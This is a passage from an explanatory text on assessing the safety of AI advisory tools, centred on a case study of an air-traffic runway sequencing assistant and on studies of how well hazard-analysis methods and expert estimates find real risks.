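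The main claim is unproven as long as any claim it depends on is unproven, but this is no reason to abandon the project. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the open objections to a safety case in a table and explains that an unresolved objection shows where the case needs more evidence or argument, not that the case will fail. The danger is that someone later copies the claims into a summary and leaves out the status column.

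### Correcting an overstated conclusion

A summary of the dose tool's assessment might read:

> The tool presents a low risk. Doctors review every recommendation, so they will catch any errors, and training will prevent overreliance.

The team's evidence supports this instead:

> The tool could recommend an overdose if it uses an old kidney result, and a doctor might not notice. The patient could be left with a long-term disability. The tool must therefore refuse to recommend a dose if the latest result is more than 24 hours old. We cannot yet rate the likelihood because our estimates range from one unnoticed error of any kind in 100 days to two a day. Work on a prototype can continue, but the hospital should not use the tool with patients until we have measured its error rate on 3,000 past cases and tested whether doctors notice deliberately planted errors.

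No data supported the word "low". The first version also treats a plan for doctors to review each dose as proof that they will find the mistakes, and it relies on untested training. The physicians in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI output critically, but wrong recommendations still lowered their scores.

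## An AI assistant for runway sequencing, assessed at two design stages

Unlike the dose tool, which was an invented example, the runway sequencing assistant exists as a prototype. It suggests the order in which aircraft should use the runway at Alicante, Spain's busiest single-runway airport. Stroeve and colleagues assessed its design at two stages and published what they found with each method and how much work each took. They found many things to improve, but when they finished, nobody had yet tested whether controllers would notice the assistant's mistakes.

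### What the assistant does

When arrivals and departures share one runway, the tower controller decides which aircraft goes next. The Intelligent Sequence Assistant proposes an order and revises it as the traffic changes. The HAIKU project developed the assistant to help controllers handle more flights safely, reduce their workload at busy times and keep track of the traffic.

*Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) describes the assistant's three parts. The first, the only one that learns from data, predicts how many seconds remain until an arriving aircraft lands. The second, an optimisation program, combines these predictions with other information, such as taxi times, to find the order in which the last aircraft finishes using the runway soonest. The third uses fixed rules to write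 a short explanation.

The developers trained the predictor on about 1,000 hours of training simulations, with roughly 10,000 landings and 10,000 departures. Stroeve and colleagues warn that it may not handle the variations and special conditions of real traffic. They give no figure for its average error, although CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety* lists a separate HAIKU report on how well the project's models perform. Even a modest error could matter, because at 40 flights an hour, the busiest traffic in the later simulation, an aircraft uses the runway every 90 seconds on average, and a 30-second error is a third of that gap.

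In one example, a Ryanair flight is about to land, a KLM flight is due to take off after it, and a British Airways flight is due to land third. The British Airways aircraft is approaching too fast. If the KLM flight took off first, the British Airways crew might have to abandon their landing and circle back for another attempt (a go-around). The assistant therefore moves British Airways ahead of KLM. Each flight has an electronic strip on the controller's screen, and the numbers on the affected strips blink.

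The controller accepts the new order by following it. To reject it, the controller clicks on the KLM flight and clears it for take-off by radio, and the assistant puts KLM back in second place on the screen. If the controller does nothing, the blinking stops after ten seconds and the new order stays on the screen. The assistant cannot move the aircraft themselves, because the controller gives every clearance by voice. But a controller who looks away for those ten seconds will look back at a changed order with no blinking to mark the change.

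The short explanation shows when the aircraft should use the runway and, after a change, which aircraft it now goes before. Venditti and colleagues designed it to take less than ten seconds to understand, while a fuller version takes up to a minute. Neither version independently checks the prediction, so if the predictor is wrong about when an aircraft will land, the explanation will probably repeat the wrong time, and the controller has to notice the mistake from the radar or the view out of the window.

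### The seven-step cycle

Before assessing the assistant, Stroeve and colleagues classed it as EASA level 2A, because it proposes solutions that the controller can reject. The first design they assessed was at level 4 for both technology and human readiness, and the second, the final prototype, had completed level 5 on both scales. They then chose seven of their ten areas of performance, leaving out security, societal sustainability and environmental sustainability.

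The assessment itself follows a cycle of seven steps, which they adapted from older methods for assessing safety risk.

| Step | What it involved for the sequencing assistant |
|---|---|
| 1. Set the objectives, scope and criteria | Judging seven areas by comparison with today's operations |
| 2. Describe the sociotechnical system | The controllers, supervisor, pilots, procedures, assistant and other equipment |
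| 3. Identify varying conditions | Distracted controllers, slow pilots, unusual winds, blocked radio, a sudden breakdown of the assistant |
| 4. Construct critical scenarios | Working out how these conditions could combine to cause harm |
| 5. Assess each area | Applying the seven methods described below |
| 6. Evaluate the results together | Grading each area and looking for trade-offs |
| 7. Improve the assessment | Finding better data or methods where the grades are too uncertain, then returning to step 5 |

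Once the grades are clear enough, the designers rework the design or move on to a more mature one. The assessors use the same scenarios for several areas, so they can see how one event affects each area. For example, bad advice that contributes to an incident raises questions about safety, human factors and legal liability.

Two of the scenarios involve one arriving and one departing aircraft. In the first, the arrival is due to go first, but the assistant calculates that the departure has time to go before it and swaps them. Something near the runway distracts the controller, who misses the change. The controller looks back at the screen, hesitates, and clears the departure for take-off in line with the new order. By now the arriving aircraft is so close that its crew have to go around to avoid a collision. The controller's delay alone could cause this, and a wrong landing time from the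 predictor would make it more likely.

In the second scenario, the assistant proposes letting the arrival go first, but the controller disagrees and clears the departure. If the assistant's prediction was right, rejecting the advice was a mistake, and the arriving aircraft may have to go around. If the prediction was wrong, the controller has correctly avoided an unnecessary delay. The prototype does not show how certain its prediction is.

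### What the methods cost

The table shows the effort for each method. The person-days assume that everyone worked full time.

| Method | Effort | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Safety scan | 1 day, 2 people | 2 |
| Focus groups and early screen designs | 5 days, 10 people | 50 |
| Sequence diagram | 2 days, 4 people | 8 |
| HAZOP | 1 day, 7 people | 7 |
| Review against 95 requirements | 1 day, 6 people | 6 |
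| Simulation with controllers | 90 days, 8 people | 720 |
| Interview on responsibility | 1 day, 2 people | 2 |
| **Total** | | **795** |

The simulation took about 91% of the total, and the other six methods together took 75 person-days. (The detailed account of the HAZOP lists six participants instead of seven, which makes almost no difference.)

### The scan, the focus groups and the diagram

The safety scan consists of 108 questions about 22 basic criteria for safe operations. One expert answered them with a moderator's help in under two hours, giving a written reason for each "yes", "partially" or "no". Nearly every topic in operational safety needed attention. For example, the designers had not yet considered fuel emergencies, hijackings or possible military activity. Other questions covered how the assistant could fail, whether anyone would detect the failure, and whether controllers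 might stop cross-checking because the assistant is usually right.

Stroeve and colleagues recommend the scan for early designs because it shows where to look, although it cannot establish whether a design is acceptable. They seem to have done it late here, since one of the answers mentions results from two simulations. If so, the designers did not have its list of gaps when it would have been most useful.

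Early focus groups with controllers and supervisors settled who would do what. The assistant would suggest at most the next three aircraft, and controllers would handle emergencies, which would take priority over its suggestions. The designers then showed controllers still pictures of the screen for normal traffic, bad weather and emergencies. This led to requirements for message length, colours and interaction speed.

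Next, the team drew a sequence diagram of the work, with help from data scientists, controllers and the interface designer. It separates the same three versions of events as the insulin pump timeline. At the start of the extract, the British Airways aircraft is already too fast and the controller has not noticed. In the diagram, the controller believes that the assistant will help if needed. Ten seconds later, the strips are blinking and the controller knows that a change is under way.

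The diagram shows no negative effect on the controller at the start, which is reasonable as long as the assistant detects the fast aircraft. If it does not, the controller will still expect help when needed, and the screen will look the same as when nothing is wrong. The team examined this failure in the HAZOP.

### Two rows from the HAZOP

The HAZOP took place in Madrid between the first and second simulations. The group had an experienced leader, a secretary, the assistant's product owner (also a tower supervisor) and three controllers who had used the assistant in the first simulation. They went through normal use, a handover between controllers and a go-around, applying guidewords to each step of the diagram. No data scientist took part, so the group considered wrong output from the assistant but not how its data or calculations might produce it.

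These two rows concern the step at which the aircraft's speed calls for a new order.

| | Missed speed-up | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Guideword | Not done | Other than |
| What the screen shows | No blinking and no change | Blinking and a new order |
| Possible causes | Software fault, lost radar data, assistant unavailable | Software fault, poor model of the aircraft's performance, biased data |
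| Possible consequences | Unsafe landing order; stress if the controller notices late; loss of trust | Unnecessary reordering; more radio calls; lost time; loss of trust, or complacency; a dangerous order |
| Existing safeguards | The controller or the flight crew notice the speed | The controller can take control of the order |
| Recommendations | Trials in which the assistant fails, to see whether controllers detect it | A short delay before reordering; an accept-or-reject function; training in spotting false alarms |

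The group judged a false alarm more serious than a missed fast aircraft. If the assistant missed one, they expected the controller to reorder the traffic as usual, perhaps a little late. A false alarm would damage controllers' and pilots' trust more, and might lead to a more dangerous order and a go-around.

There is a good argument for this ranking. Controllers already have to spot fast aircraft without an assistant, so a missed speed-up leaves them no worse off than today, provided they are still looking. A false alarm is a hazard that the assistant creates. The table also lists two people who might catch a missed speed-up, but only the controller for a false alarm.

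However, the ranking depends on controllers continuing to look for excess speed themselves, and overreliance would make them do this less. The assistant can detect excess speed when an aircraft is farther out than controllers would normally notice it, and controllers who get used to these early warnings may start to wait for them. In the second simulation, controllers valued the assistant mainly as an extra safety net. If they use it that way, a missed warning is more dangerous than the HAZOP group assumed, and the team should reassess that row.

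Neither row clearly covers the error in the first critical scenario, where the assistant puts a departure in front of an arrival that is closer than predicted. A false alarm about a fast aircraft would often just make a departure wait unnecessarily. A team could separate these two errors by using "late" and "early" to describe the predicted landing time itself, and a data scientist could help explain when each is likely.

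The session led to changes in the design and plans for training. For example, the group worried that heavy traffic might cause repeated reorderings, so the designers limited each reordering to three strips. The controllers suggested using the assistant only some of the time, to maintain their skills. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* adds that they would probably turn to it when their workload was high. That may preserve their skills in quiet periods, but they would then be using the assistant when they have the least time to check it.

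The HAZOP left the controllers and the product owner confident that they had tested the assistant's weaknesses and could compensate for its failures. But everyone in the meeting knew which failure they were discussing, so the HAZOP could not test the hardest part of the task, which is noticing that something is wrong while watching other aircraft and talking to pilots in the tower.

### A "yes" that the simulation called into question

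After the first simulation, the design team spent a day with human-factors specialists reviewing the assistant against the 95 HAIQU requirements that applied to it. They found that it met most of them. Several of the unmet requirements concerned the information shown to the controller. The assistant did not display how uncertain its advice was, which data it had ignored, or what trade-offs it had made. The designers thought that showing trade-offs would demand too much of a busy controller, but that later versions could include them in the more detailed explanations.

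One question was whether the assistant can detect that a user has misunderstood it and tell the user. The designers answered "yes", because the strip blinks and displays an exclamation mark when a controller does something strange and potentially unsafe. The feature existed, but in the second simulation some controllers found its message unclear and asked the designers what the blinking and the exclamation mark meant.

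The assistant could also flag a correct action, because it checks the controller's actions against its own calculations, and its predicted landing time may be wrong. The designers would have to word the alert so that it prompts the controller to check without implying that the controller has made a mistake.

### Eight sessions in the simulator

In spring 2025, eight licensed tower controllers each worked through a long session in a full training simulator of the Alicante tower. They were 23 to 48 years old and had 3 to 17 years of experience. After training with the assistant, they could choose whether to use it. Traffic rose to 40 arrivals and departures an hour during the session, and the researchers interviewed each controller afterwards.

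The controllers liked the clear explanations and the early warnings of conflicts. All of them agreed that the assistant adapted properly when they changed the order themselves. They wanted changes to be easier to notice, texts to be shorter, the order to update with less delay, and explanations to come earlier so that they had more time to react. They also wanted optional sounds for critical warnings.

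The results on efficiency were weaker. The optimisation program tries to minimise the total time flights need on the runway, but controllers found its suggestions rather conservative and sometimes inefficient. Controllers also differ in how much margin they prefer, and the assistant did not adapt to their individual styles. The assistant began as a tool for making better use of the runway, but the people who tried it valued its warnings more.

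Interviews are weak evidence on one test objective, which was that the assistant must recognise when a controller's sequence is poor and suggest a better one. Some controllers thought it handled such situations well, and others gave no specific feedback. To check this objective properly, the researchers would need to compare the controller's sequence with the assistant's in the same traffic and measure which kept safer gaps or caused less delay.

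The most important omission is a test with wrong advice. Stroeve and colleagues report that detection of the assistant's errors "has yet to be tested", although the HAZOP group had recommended trials in which the assistant fails and the second simulation came after the HAZOP. They do not explain why. The recommendation on false alarms may have made the test easy to postpone, because it allowed the test to wait for a further trial or for training at readiness level 7 or above. By then, the assistant would already be moving into a real tower. A hazard log entry with an owner and the deadline "before the second simulation" might have prevented the delay.

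Planting some errors would probably have added little work to the 720 person-days that the simulation already took. A perfect result from only eight controllers would still have been compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%, but the test would have had a good chance of revealing a common problem. The researchers would also have learned little about new controllers, since everyone in the trial had worked for at least three years without the assistant.

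### Who would answer for an accident

The last method was an interview with a director of the air traffic organisation helping to develop the assistant. A safety and human-factors expert asked 40 questions, mainly about accountability and responsibility, and asked the director to imagine a near miss on the runway after the assistant had entered service. In this scenario, reports of the incident had appeared on local and national social media, and both an AI error and the controller's overreliance on the assistant might have contributed.

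The director described a clear procedure. The safety director would take charge, and the organisation would relieve the controller, suspend the assistant, store its records and restore the service, probably at lower capacity. The interview also revealed gaps, such as how responsibility would be divided among the developers. Asked which problem most needed research, the director chose "skill fade", the gradual loss of the skills that controllers would need if the AI failed.

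Many of the answers described intentions, because the organisation does not yet use AI in its operations. When the interviewer asked whether the organisation monitors the AI's performance and error rates, the director replied "100%!" and promised constant supervision. But the assessors list the lack of any defined approach to monitoring risk as a weakness in their table. They say they would ask for documents to support the answers in a real assessment, such as crisis plans, risk assessment results and formal notes of meetings.

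Legal liability is even less certain. Stroeve and colleagues point out that a controller might be liable for following wrong advice or for ignoring right advice, because the controller has the final say at level 2A. They argue that blaming the controller's complacency would often be unfair, since people naturally come to rely on a tool that usually works. Air traffic organisations try to protect staff who make honest mistakes, so that they keep reporting problems. A prosecution after an early accident with AI could make staff less willing to report them.

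Personal settings would complicate matters further. Venditti and colleagues write that users can already adjust the time separation between consecutive flights. If an accident happened after a controller had set the assistant to leave smaller margins, a court might consider that choice.

### Ratings with more than one colour

To combine the results, the assessors showed each area's grade as a colour (green for acceptable, orange for tolerable, red for unacceptable) and used more than one colour where they were unsure. If an area has all three colours, they knew too little to rule out any grade. The table gives the ratings in words.

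| Area | First stage | Second stage | A reason for remaining concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Any of the three | Acceptable or tolerable | Controllers may not detect a wrong order |
| Resilience | Any of the three | Acceptable or tolerable | The predictor learned from simulated traffic |
| Human factors | Any of the three | Acceptable or tolerable | Controllers may rely on the assistant too much |
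| Accountability | Any of the three | Acceptable or tolerable | Nobody has defined how to monitor the risks |
| Responsibility | Any of the three | Any of the three | The developers' responsibilities are unclear |
| Liability | Not assessed | Tolerable or unacceptable | The controller may be liable after bad advice |
| Efficiency | Not assessed | Tolerable | The advice is conservative and ignores working styles |

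This display is less misleading than a single score would be. A manager can see that responsibility was as uncertain at the second stage as at the first, and that the assessors could not call any of the seven areas clearly acceptable. But when an area loses its red, the colours do not show whether the design improved or the assessors learned more about it, so the manager also needs the accompanying list of reasons.

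That list also casts doubt on the safety rating. It classes possible overreliance as both negative and uncertain, along with the danger that a controller might miss a wrong order and so contribute to a runway incursion (an aircraft being on the runway when it should not be). No one had tested how often controllers would miss such errors, and the assessors did not estimate how often the predictor would cause them in real traffic. By their own rule, they should probably have kept red as a possibility for safety. The controllers' approval of the warnings counts in the assistant's favour, but it does not rule out an unacceptable risk from wrong warnings. Stroeve and colleagues call the ratings illustrative, however, so it would be unfair to treat them as a formal safety verdict.

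### Back to the designers

Venditti and colleagues had expected the assistant to reach technology readiness level 6 by the end of 2025. After the simulation, Stroeve and colleagues concluded that it had not reached level 6 on either scale and could not move on to level 7, which would have meant tests in an operational environment. They gave the designers a list of improvements instead:

- retrain the predictor with data from real operations;
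- show how certain each suggestion is;
- make changes of order easier to notice, and explain them sooner;
- train controllers to recognise conditions in which the advice is less reliable;
- have controllers work regularly without the assistant;
- define who is responsible for what, and how to monitor the risks.

The design and management teams accepted all the published recommendations. One of them, to consider adapting the advice to each controller's style, shows why it helps to assess several areas together. Adapting the advice might improve efficiency, but it could also weaken the assistant as a safety net, increase legal risks and make teamwork harder if colleagues' assistants leave different margins.

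The assessors also proposed three ways to reduce the uncertainty. The first is to plant wrong suggestions in further simulations and see whether controllers detect them. These should include missed speed-ups, false alarms and arrivals that are closer than predicted, since each could lead to a different mistake. The second is to test the predictor on real traffic and unusual conditions, such as abnormal winds and military aircraft. The third is to build a computer model of the controllers, pilots and assistant to estimate the probability of a runway incursion. The first two would supply some of the numbers the model needs. HAIKU ended in August 2025, according to TRIMIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, so this work will need another source of funding.

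### How far the case can be generalised

Stroeve and colleagues acknowledge that they used mainly qualitative methods, and say that quantitative ones were not possible because the prototype had only reached level 6. That explanation is not fully convincing, because their toolbox lists agent-based simulation as usable from level 2 and they recommend it as a next step for this prototype. A lack of data or time seems a more likely obstacle.

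They have also not compared their framework with other approaches, so the case cannot show whether all seven methods were worth using. The published results suggest that the methods overlapped considerably. The scan and the HAZOP, which together took 9 person-days, both raised the danger of undetected errors, and the simulation left it unresolved. But only the simulation showed that controllers found some alerts unclear and the advice too conservative. A comparison would ideally involve a separate team, because one of the three assessors, Barry Kirwan, also co-wrote Venditti and colleagues' paper on the assistant's explanations.

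Finally, the framework does not cover generative AI or systems that keep learning during use. The second exclusion could affect later versions of this assistant, because the early focus groups asked for it to learn continuously from controllers' feedback, and some controllers in the simulation wanted it to adapt to them. If the designers add either feature, the assistant in the tower will gradually become different from the one the team assessed, and Stroeve and colleagues do not yet have a method for assessing such changes.

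## What early assessments miss

No tower uses the sequencing assistant yet, so nobody can say how many of its hazards the assessors overlooked. In older industries, researchers have compared hazard analyses of chemical plants with real accidents, and have given several teams the same system to see whether they find the same dangers. AI has much less evidence of this kind, so an assessor has to judge how far the older results apply to it.

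### How much of what goes wrong can analysts foresee?

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants, plus 18 from a data bank. They judged that four methods, including HAZOP and FMEA, would have identified 55% of the contributing causes if analysts had applied them to the whole plant. The share was 66% for causes in the physical equipment, 49% for human actions, and only 33% for management and the flow of information.

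The hardest causes to identify included maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis, where operators misunderstand what the process is doing. Misdiagnosis matters most for AI, because the nurse makes this mistake in the insulin pump timeline. Suokas and Pyy called for new methods to deal with it. Analysts using STPA, a later method, look directly for what each controller wrongly believes, so a team that uses it today might do better.

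However, nobody ran the four methods on these plants. Suokas and Pyy already knew what had happened when they judged what the methods would have found, and causes look easier to foresee in hindsight. The true share could therefore be lower than 55%.

Suokas's 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, tested HAZOP by having analysts study the same object separately and comparing their results with each other, with the results of other methods and with real accidents. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) reports that HAZOP found 89% of the hazards that turned up in Suokas's experiment and that it is designed to look for, but only 71% of the hazards in accident reports. A list of hazards can therefore look more complete when compared with other lists than when compared with accidents. In one case, the most experienced practitioner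 found the fewest hazards.

### Two contractors and one requirement

A team assessing a new AI system has no accident reports to check its list of hazards against, but it can compare the list with a second team's. Caseley and colleagues tried this method with two contractors competing to supply the UK Ministry of Defence with equipment for a mobile land platform. Both contractors worked from the same user requirement and safety standard, and they spent almost the same number of hours (344 and 350) on three tasks related to finding hazards. Independent auditors compared their hazard logs halfway through the competition and again at the end.

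| | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards on contractor 1's list | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards on contractor 2's list | 33 | 41 |
| Hazards on both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Hazards on at least one list | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total, including those nobody found | 67.5 | 46.9 |

The estimate in the last row uses capture-recapture, a method biologists developed to count animals. They catch some fish, tag them and put them back, then see how many fish in a second catch have tags. Halfway through the assessment, contractor 1 had found 22 of the 33 hazards that contractor 2 had found, or two thirds. If the 45 hazards contractor 1 had found were also two thirds of all hazards, the total would be 45 ÷ ⅔ = 67.5, which leaves about 11 that neither contractor had found. By the end, the same calculation gives only about one unfound hazard.

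Caseley and colleagues conclude that it may be reasonable to expect to find about 85% of hazards early in a project. Some of the improvement may come from the auditors, though, because a different person did the second comparison, and deciding whether two descriptions mean the same hazard takes judgement. For example, one contractor wrote "human error" where the other listed stress, poor training and poor manuals.

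The calculation also assumes that the two teams search independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. These assumptions are a serious problem for AI. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, of which 60 are familiar and 40 come from the way its developers trained the model. Two teams without a data scientist each find 90% of the familiar hazards and none of the others. Each list has 54 hazards, and about 49 appear on both. The formula then gives a total of 60, which would mean that each team found 90% of the hazards, when each found 54%.

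A second team is therefore most useful if its members know different things from the first. Another group of radiographers and roboticists might well have overlooked training data, as the MammoBot group did. A second list can still reveal ordinary oversights, such as the excessive vibration that one of the defence contractors missed and the poor ventilation that the other missed.

The contractors also disagreed about severity. They gave the same rating to 23 of the 35 hazards they both found. Seven ratings differed by one level and three by two. In the other two cases, one contractor rated the hazard negligible and the other catastrophic. Some of the differences were reasonable because one design used more toxic materials, but the auditors could find this out only by asking. An organisation with a single team would not see such differences, so nothing would prompt it to ask.

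### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Between 1998 and 2001, a European project called ASSURANCE compared seven teams' analyses of the risks at the same plant for storing and unloading liquid ammonia. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results. The teams came from regulators, research institutes, a university and a consultancy. They visited the plant once and shared the answers to their questions.

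All seven identified the most important hazards, although they used different methods and their scenarios differed in detail. Their estimates of how often accidents would happen differed much more. The table shows the range for some scenarios.

| Accident | Highest estimate | Lowest estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm that unloads trucks breaks or comes loose | Once in 480 years | Once in 6.7 million years | 14,000 |
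| The arm that unloads ships breaks or comes loose | Once in 125 years | Once in 77,000 years | 615 |
| The refrigerated tank ruptures | Once in 1 million years | Once in 100 million years | 100 |
| The main feeding pipe has a major leak | Once in 220,000 years | Once in 5.6 million years | 26 |

Many of the differences came from choices that readers can't see in the final number. For the same feeding pipe, one team counted 10 metres and another 1,000. Some teams ignored that certain pipes were used for only part of the year. Others took different failure rates from the same data source. Lauridsen and colleagues call this "operational" uncertainty, because it comes from how analysts work rather than from a lack of scientific knowledge.

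The differences were large enough to change decisions about what people could build near the plant. Using the same invented population, the teams calculated how many people a single accident could affect at a frequency of once in 100,000 years. Their answers ranged from 20 to 2,000.

A team's own error bars may not reflect how much its estimate would differ from another team's. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which each team's stated range was much narrower than the spread between the teams. The dose tool team's range looks very wide, but another team could reasonably produce one that barely overlaps it.

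Six of the teams calculated frequencies, and they largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely. This supports using early estimates to compare hazards rather than to measure them. The seventh team counted the independent failures needed to cause each accident, without considering how strong each barrier was, and its ranking was very different. Ranking the dose tool's hazards by the number of safeguards could have the same problem. A doctor's quick glance and a software block would each count as one safeguard, although the block is probably much more reliable.

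The agreement on the main hazards is encouraging, but Lauridsen and colleagues warn against extending that finding to accident prevention, because the methods differ greatly in their ability to identify hazards and ways to prevent them. Ammonia storage was a familiar technology, and the project did not analyze human and managerial factors in detail. Those factors cause much of the trouble in AI systems that advise people. AI teams also lack long-established tables of failure rates, so their estimates are unlikely to agree better than those for the ammonia plant.

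### Predicting human error

Some specialists estimate how often people will make mistakes. Kirwan, Kennedy and colleagues (1997), in *The validation of three human reliability quantification techniques*, tested such estimates on 30 tasks with error rates known from real data. Thirty practitioners took part, ten using each technique. On average, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of 10 of the true rate, and 38% were within a factor of 3.

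This is useful for sorting tasks into rough groups. But if the estimate is that one user in 100 will make a mistake, the true rate could easily be one in 10 or one in 1,000. The techniques also grew out of conventional work, such as reading instruments and operating valves. Noticing that a usually reliable AI is wrong is a different task, and the experiments with deliberately wrong advice show that how often people miss the error varies greatly with experience. An assessor should expect these techniques to be less accurate for AI until someone repeats the test on tasks like this.

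### When to believe an expert

In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) reviewed research from several fields to find out when expert judgements about safety deserve special weight. They concluded that these judgements plausibly do so only when experts are reasoning about a specific cause and effect that they understand well. An engineer can use physical laws to predict whether a beam will hold a load, but an expert estimating how often a new kind of accident will happen has few past cases and no well-understood mechanism to work from.

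Experience improves people's forecasts only if they find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who estimates that a system will fail once in 10,000 years never does. Rae and Alexander cite research in which experts gave narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate. Insurance underwriters did slightly better than lay people at judging death rates, but they worked with that kind of data every day.

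For MammoBot, this means that a radiographer's opinion is good evidence of what a wrong posture would do to a patient, but not of how often the posture model will be wrong, however many X-rays they have taken. A hazard table usually puts both judgements in the same row, under the same expert group, so readers may well trust them equally.

Asking several experts helps, and a simple average of their estimates works about as well as more elaborate methods. Suppose two experts estimate 10 and 40 errors a year and the true figure is 20. They are wrong by 10 and 20, but their average, 25, is wrong by only 5, because one guessed too low and the other too high. If they had guessed 10 and 14, both too low, their average of 12 would be wrong by 8, which is no better on average than picking one at random. Averaging cannot correct a mistake that all the experts share. Rae and Alexander found many papers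 that combine opinions with complicated mathematics, but no evidence that this makes forecasts of risk more accurate.

They suggest using assessments more to describe risks and the strength of the evidence than to quantify them. That suits early AI design well, although designers still have to decide which hazards to deal with first. They mostly argue that evidence is missing. They do not show that expert estimates of safety risk are always poor, and such estimates may still be better than none.

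### Does a better method find more?

Few good studies have tested whether a different method would help analysts miss fewer hazards. In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues screened more than 600 papers, kept 20, and found no clear winner in comparisons between traditional methods and newer ones such as STPA. They then ran their own comparison in 2021 on driverless haul trucks, automated underground mining and a remotely controlled coal plant.

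Eight or nine people from the industry attended each one-day workshop and tried four methods. These included an ordinary hazard review (HAZID) and SAfER, a method for examining how people might decide what to do in normal and unexpected situations. The scores are averages out of 5.

| Method | Overall effectiveness | Ease of learning |
|---|---|---|
| SAfER | 3.96 | 3.50 |
| STPA | 3.83 | 3.25 |
| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 |
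| FMECA (FMEA with a rating of each failure) | 3.70 | 3.63 |

The differences in effectiveness are tiny, and the researchers had no ratings from the end of the truck workshop. Participants spent only about 75 minutes on each method, and nobody finished a full SAfER analysis. The planned order was the same each time, so participants had already discussed the system three times before they reached STPA. More importantly, the scores measure participants' opinions of the methods, not how many real hazards each one found. Hassall and colleagues recommend combining parts of several methods, which is sensible, but their data cannot really test this.

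Combining methods still leaves gaps. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues used SHARD and STPA, as the MammoBot team did, on a robot that helps people put on shoes, a jacket or a surgical gown. Their *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (2021) reports 105 hazards from robot errors and 41 from user errors. One researcher carried out both analyses, and another then looked for what the analyses had missed.

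The second researcher found three weaknesses in the methods. They did not fully address the timing of actions that the robot and the person perform together. They covered how a relative or a pet might distract the user, but not how the robot might injure the relative or the pet. They also dealt only briefly with effects that build up over time. For example, repeated small annoyances could make someone stop trusting the robot, and too much help could make them dependent on it. The researchers suggest adding the guideword "periodically" to prompt questions about repetition, which a health professional would answer.

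A standard safeguard can become a hazard. Rules for industrial robots often call for an emergency stop to avoid a collision. But if a robot helping a frail person dress stops while the person has one arm in a sleeve, or is leaning on it for balance, the stop itself could hurt them.

These gaps are plausible, but they come from one reviewer's reading of one analyst's work. Nobody compared the list with what happened when people used the robot, and a larger team might have thought of the pets. It is harder to blame the analyst for missing the long-term effects, since nothing in a description of a single dressing session would suggest them.

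Changing who takes part in an assessment may help as much as changing the method. In *X-HAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2025) took their ethical version of HAZOP to a school, after first trying it with five researchers. Thirteen students aged 13 to 17 considered a robot that reminds people to take medicine, offers video calls when they seem lonely, and suggests exercise. Across the two workshops, participants found 16 ethical hazards, three of which do not appear in the British standard on robot ethics.

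One of the three is "cultural flattening", in which people lose touch with their own culture because the robot constantly prompts them to move or socialise. It seems to have come from the students, because Menon and Rainer's (2025) account of the first workshop, in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, does not list it. The students were also quicker than the researchers to notice that some cultures value stillness and silence more than others.

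Of the students who answered the question, 75% thought they would have missed at least one hazard without the guidewords. No group worked without guidewords to check this, and neither workshop had time to apply them all. Menon and Rainer argue that creativity is essential for finding such hazards, but their main test of this involved 11 writers who used guidewords to criticise each other's fiction. Most of the writers found the guidewords helpful, which is far from showing that creative teams find more hazards. It is also still unknown whether the three new hazards will ever affect a real user.

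### A safeguard that existed on paper

In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software failed, but was looking at a phone.

*Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023) attributes the death to two design decisions. The designers chose not to alert the driver when the vision system had trouble identifying something ahead, and they gave the car no way to detect a distracted driver. They treated neither function as an important requirement. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, so an alert could have given the driver some time to react. But if the vision system often had trouble, the alarm would have sounded often too, and drivers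 might have learned to ignore it.

The Board blamed the driver for not watching the road, but also blamed Uber's risk assessment and its poor supervision of drivers. Hassall and colleagues quote the Board's finding that Uber lacked adequate ways of dealing with "operators' automation complacency". Some months earlier, Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which removed someone who might have noticed the phone.

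An early assessment could have found this hazard without a running car by applying the guideword "not done" to "the driver brakes". Decades of research had already shown that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. The hazard is easy to miss because "a safety driver supervises" looks sufficient in the safeguards column. An assessor should ask what will keep the driver watching the road in the fourth hour of an uneventful shift, and should not count the safeguard until the designers have tested their answer.

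### Good models, poor results

Other problems are difficult to find without real users. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever source they would normally use at home.

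| Who answered | Share who named a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The language models alone | 94.9% |
| Simulated users (played by a language model) with a language model | 60.7% |
| Real people with a language model | At most 34.5% |
| Real people with their usual sources | 47.0% |

The models alone chose the right action in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in at most 44.2%, which was no better than the control group. Some people left out important symptoms. The models often mentioned a correct condition along with wrong ones, and people did not know which to choose.

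An assessment team that had only the first row would have expected the models to help people greatly. Simulated users would have lowered that expectation but left it far too high, probably because a language model describes symptoms more completely than a worried person does. A HAZOP could have listed "the user leaves out a symptom" as a deviation, but it could not have shown that such problems would cancel out the whole benefit of the model's knowledge.

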